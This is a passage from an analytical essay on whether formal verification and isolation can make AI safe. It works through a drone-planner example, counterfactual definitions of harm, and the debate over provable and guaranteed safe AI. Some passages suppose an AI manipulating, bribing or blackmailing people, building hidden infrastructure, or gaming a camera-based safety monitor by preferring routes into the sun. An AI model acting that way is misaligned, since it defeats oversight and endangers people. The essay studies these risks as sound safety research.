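Planner B satisfies Secure but hurts people, so Secure(x) does not imply that x hurts nobody. The same argument applies to any property that some programs in the partition have and others lack, such as choosing short routes.

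A more detailed theorem of the same kind would not help, because neither seL4's integrity rule for messages nor the purge in noninterference depends on what a message contains. If an engineer swaps the coordinates that the two planners send, every integrity or noninterference statement that was true before is still true, but the planner that used to be harmless now directs the drone to land on people. To prevent this, the engineer can remove the arrow, which leaves the drone without a route, or add a program that reads the waypoints.

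Harm also depends on things outside the computer, since the square may be empty on Tuesday and full on market day. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post critical of provable AI safety, made a similar point about software. One can prove that a C program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server, one would need the code of that server and of every other system the program might reach. The commenter considered this far beyond any verification technique they knew of, and thought that verifying the effects of a piece of DNA on human biology would be much harder still.

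### When a bound on the worst case is enough

The theorem holds for planner B as well as planner A, so it limits the worst that any planner can do. Write effects(x) for everything that program x can bring about outside its partition, and Allowed for everything the policy permits. The theorem gives

effects(x) ⊆ Allowed, for every program x

If nothing that the policy permits can hurt anyone, then

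Allowed ∩ Harmful = ∅

and no program in the partition can hurt anyone, however clever or malicious it is. Kernel researchers can prove the first line once for all systems. The second line is about people, and somebody has to establish it for each system.

Moon and Varshney's containment theorem has the form of the first line. They compare it to control rods that drop into a reactor by gravity when active control fails, and to relief valves that open at a set pressure whatever the cause. The comparison is apt, and it also shows how much a general mechanism depends on a local fact. A relief valve works without anyone diagnosing the fault, but an engineer had to know the strength of the vessel to choose the pressure.

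The bound is strongest for an AI system with no outlet, which may change only its own memory. To conclude that it harms nobody, we need to know only that its memory, heat and power use hurt nobody and that no unmodeled channel leads out. The seL4 proofs don't rule out timing channels. But such a system is useless until somebody reads its results, and reading them gives it an outlet.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system with a slightly wider output channel. It interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add proved facts to a library. They argue that its actions could not meaningfully influence the real world. That is plausible while only mathematicians read the library. But a correct theorem could show how to break a cipher that banks rely on, and the proof checker would accept it, so someone would still have to decide which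 facts to publish.

If the drone's planner can send only four messages (fly to field 1, fly to field 2, hover, or return home), each message carries at most two bits, and a reviewer can consider the four actions one at a time. If the planner could instead choose any waypoint in a square kilometer, at one-meter spacing and 100 heights, it would have 100 million messages, or about 27 bits, far too many to review individually.

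Even with four messages, the reviewer has to consider sequences of them. A planner that alternates between field 1 and field 2 until the battery runs out will bring the drone down somewhere between them, perhaps on a road. Preventing this requires a battery rule from someone who knows how far the drone can fly.

Narrowing a channel does not prevent harm when every message on it can hurt someone. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a system that decides from brain scans whether to recommend surgery. It is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it sometimes overlooks an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The recommendation is a single bit, and either answer is right for some patients and wrong for others.

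A geofence instead limits what the messages may contain. The policy now has an arrow from the planner to the geofence and another from the geofence to the flight software, but none directly from the planner to the flight software. The geofence forwards a waypoint only if it lies inside a zone Z. If Z is a fenced field with nobody in it, planner B cannot send the drone to the square.

Someone had to survey the field and draw Z, and its shape matters. If Z is L-shaped and bends around a playground, a waypoint in each arm passes the check, but the straight line between them may cross the playground. The geofence must therefore check the whole path, or Z must contain the straight line between any two of its points. Z also needs a margin for wind and the drone's stopping distance.

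Then a club holds a match on the field. Every waypoint is still inside Z and every theorem still holds, but planner B can now reach a crowd. The engineer can add a rule that the drone must stay 30 meters away from any person. The monitor that enforces this rule needs a camera and software that recognizes people, and that software can fail, as Uber's did in Tempe. The kernel's proof is unchanged and ensures that the planner cannot switch the monitor off or reach the motors some other way, but recognizing people depends entirely on the monitor.

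No bound of this kind requires the drone to do anything useful. If the drone is carrying a defibrillator and Z excludes the only route, a patient may die even if every rule holds. Whether the geofence has harmed the patient depends on how harm is defined.

### Harm as a comparison between two courses of events

Philosophers have mostly defined harm in a way that resembles noninterference. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Noninterference is defined by a similar comparison, but of what an observer sees with and without a partition's actions, rather than how well off a person is with and without one action.

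*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the account into a formula and illustrates it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so survival statistics don't distinguish the treatments. But treatment 1 harms no one, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it.

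Let a be what the agent did, y the outcome, ā a default action for comparison, and U the person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. Leaving out the background circumstances, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(ā would have led to y*, given a and y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. The maximum keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Richens and colleagues define benefit in the mirror-image way and prove that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. In the example, both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them, so an agent meant to avoid harm has to give the last term extra weight.

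A recording of one run can't establish noninterference, and survival statistics can't establish harm, because noninterference and harm both depend on what would have happened otherwise. A tester can restart a computer from the same state and run it again without the suspect partition. But nobody can treat a patient and also leave the same patient untreated, so an investigator has to infer the other outcome from a causal model, which may be wrong.

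If an action never changes the outcome for a person, then y* always equals y and h is zero. A noninterference policy that treated the person as a partition, with no arrow from the planner to them, would therefore rule out harm by this definition. It would also rule out helping the person, and a drone would violate it if the person heard its propellers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar requirement, that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, as an example of a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

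Beckers and colleagues show that even this would not settle every case. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs what it takes to be a rebel camp, but the camp belongs to refugees whom the rebels were about to kill. The refugees would all have died anyway, so comparing outcomes shows no harm, although most people would say that the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues handle this with a definition of causation that holds selected facts as they actually were. The rebels in fact killed nobody, and with that fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb. Whether the drone interfered depends on what counts as an observation, because it changed how the refugees died but not whether they survived the day.

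Their definition has two main conditions. The person's utility must be below a default level, and the event, compared with some alternative, must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. Whether an event counts as harm depends heavily on the default, even when the causes and the money involved are the same. A diner who leaves no tip in the United States harms the waiter, who ends up worse off than waiters there can normally expect. In a country where nobody expects tips, the same diner has merely failed to help.

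The available alternatives also matter. In another example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead. It would hit that car in eight seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing and concludes that the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him in the stricter sense that Beckers and colleagues define, because the alternative was better. Their definition doesn't settle whether alerting Bob was a better alternative, which is what he and the manufacturer disagree about.

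Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default utility, which can change whether an outcome counts as harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm by this definition, because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues consider that wrong. If an approved procedure were the default for an AI system, nothing the system did under that procedure could count as harm.

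A noninterference policy needs neither a utility nor a default to compare outcomes against, because any observable difference, good or bad, violates it. An engineer who wants to prove something about harm has to supply both. Nora Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that a specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a default of doing nothing. That default works for advice or a medical treatment. But a drone that does nothing in mid-air could fall on people below, so someone who knows the aircraft would have to define "nothing" as landing or hovering.

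### The dispute over provable AI safety

Some researchers have proposed making advanced AI safe by proof, and their plans rely on the same worst-case bound. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.

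Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof of its compliance. Dangerous devices, such as drones and machines that make DNA, would check each action against a formal rule before taking it. People would write the specifications, with help from AI. One of their example rules, "Nobody gets into this computer without valid credentials", is a security property like those in HACMS. Other rules require a model of the world outside the computer. Preventing a plane from flying into buildings requires a map, and ensuring that a design program produces only molecules "provably safe for humans" requires a theory of human biology. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with rules like the one about credentials, before worrying about how to formalize "don't drive humanity extinct".

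One of their arguments uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable attacker may find it. The argument gives a good reason to look for proofs once someone has written the property down, but it doesn't help anyone write the property, and it covers the physical world only as far as the axioms describe that world.

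The larger group around Dalrymple, which included Tegmark and Omohundro, addressed this gap in 2024. Their framework combines a world model that predicts what an AI system's outputs will lead to, a safety specification that describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the outputs meet the specification according to the model. The group also included Joseph Halpern, who helped write the causal definition of harm, and they cite that definition as a possible starting point. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about borderline cases. Showing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, while showing that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

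"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The top world-model level uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. An isolation theorem comes close, since apart from its assumptions about the hardware, it doesn't depend on what surrounds the computer. But on the specification scale it would reach only about level 3, which covers handwritten specifications of limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. HACMS could do without a world model largely because it specified only a few limited properties.

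Errors in a world model weaken any guarantee that relies on it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a drone that takes one step per second for 1,000 seconds, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

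Dickson doubted that anyone could build such models in the near term. He noted that engineers had verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered only how the program ran, not the landing. According to one analysis he cited, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. His main example was DNA. He argued that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He also asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes.

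One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple's group made, since the group had proposed DNA machines that cannot make certain listed pathogens. The objection is partly right. The group does suggest such machines as an early goal, and Dickson's argument has little force against them because a program can compare a sequence with a list, although a list would miss a pathogen that nobody has thought of. But another of the group's examples is an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set bound, and Dickson's argument is strong against that proposal.

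Omohundro answered that engineers could design systems for verification from the start, so they would not have to verify arbitrary systems. He also described a narrower goal of making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and wrote that his eventual design would require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

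*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers the objection about models. Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, as in a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The drone's model can assume that people may move in any direction at up to 8 meters per second, without predicting where each person will walk. After five seconds a person could be anywhere within 40 meters of where they started, and the drone must be able to stay out of that circle. This is a safe assumption about how people can move, but it means the drone has to keep well away from everyone.

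The equivalent for minds is much harder to see. Ammann presented the approach as suited to AI systems that might be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with them directly. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how one would construct a sound approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If one assumes the worst, that any text might lead its reader to do anything, the only safe output is no text. The same commenter suspected that the proposal amounted to not building such systems, or to using them only for tasks whose solutions a program can check, and asked what share of valuable work such tasks make up.

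There is more agreement about software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said he broadly favored using AI to produce verified programs, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. In another discussion of Ammann's reply, a critic called it "risible" to expect proofs of non-trivial safety properties, while a second commenter defended what the reply said about software security.

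The main public program based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, has since moved in that direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began it in 2024. The program originally planned to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. According to Ammann, who now directs the program, AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The program therefore turned to tools for producing proofs with AI and to making society more resilient.

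In its *Safeguarded AI* announcement, ARIA shifted the main focus of the programme's applied work from physical systems to cybersecurity, and Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that this is feasible. Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA is spending 22 million pounds on eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, and it lists containing AI agents among the projects' possible uses.

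Ammann attributes the changes to the pace of AI and to politics, so they don't prove that the wider plan was impossible. But the work that continued relies mostly on specifications that don't have to define harm to people.

### Which harms pass through a boundary that a program can check

Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Moon and Varshney similarly argue that the most serious failures of AI agents, such as the theft of model weights, all require the agent to cross a boundary. Dickson gives the examples of a chatbot that misinforms people and a DNA sequence with unknown effects.

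These positions are more compatible than they look. Misinformation also crosses a boundary, as text on a screen, but a check at the boundary works only if it can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. It can identify a network connection to an address that isn't on the list, but not a true photograph shown in a misleading context, because the image file is the same in a harmless context. So the argument about boundaries is sound for the failures that Moon and Varshney list, but not all serious harms are of that kind.

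An engineer can also move the boundary so that the check surrounds the dangerous thing instead of the AI system, as a check on the gym's server would have done. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that capable AI systems will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. Rather than check conversations, they would put the checks in the hardware that launches a missile or makes DNA, so that a manipulated person could not complete the act. This protects against harms that need a particular machine, but not against a chatbot persuading someone to stop taking their medicine.

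The protection isolation can offer against AI therefore depends partly on facts nobody has established, such as what share of the worst outcomes would require a machine that people can guard. Omohundro's commenter, who imagined an AI building its own factories, thought that share would be too small. If nearly all of the worst outcomes required a DNA machine, a payment system or somebody else's computer, a modest set of well-guarded boundaries would do a great deal to prevent them.

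### Who writes the policy

As AI gets better at proof, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over writing code and proofs, and by 2026 language models were writing the proofs for Moon and Varshney's framework. Ammann notes that as proof takes less effort, trust rests more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to examine. Part of her program seeks ways to show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions. Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behavior face theoretical limits as well as practical ones. One of Young's results is that checking even simplified statements about meaning is computationally intractable. Such results concern the hardest cases, so they are weaker evidence against a narrow rule that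 engineers designed to be checkable.

A specification can also fail if it relies on a measurable proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match people's judgment in normal use but stop matching it when a capable system optimizes against it. The drone's rule about people would cover only those its camera detects. A planner rewarded for speed might learn to prefer routes into the sun, where the camera misses people. This would not break isolation, because the planner would only be choosing waypoints, which the policy allows.

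Different rules take different knowledge to write. A security engineer can write the rule about credentials, and biologists can compile a list of pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have public deliberation set the acceptable level of risk, and they see an advantage in a written specification because outsiders could inspect and dispute it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning the release of artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as with drugs. But drug companies get their numbers from trials on people, in which doctors record whatever goes wrong, so nobody has to define every possible harm in advance.

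Even a public process would have to choose a baseline. Suppose a company wants to make deliveries by drone over a housing estate. Every flight makes the residents slightly worse off compared with a quiet sky, through noise and a small risk of a crash, but may make them safer compared with the delivery vans that the drones would replace. Beckers and colleagues regard room for such disagreement as a strength of their definition, because it shows what the two sides would have to settle. Ammann's program includes research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.
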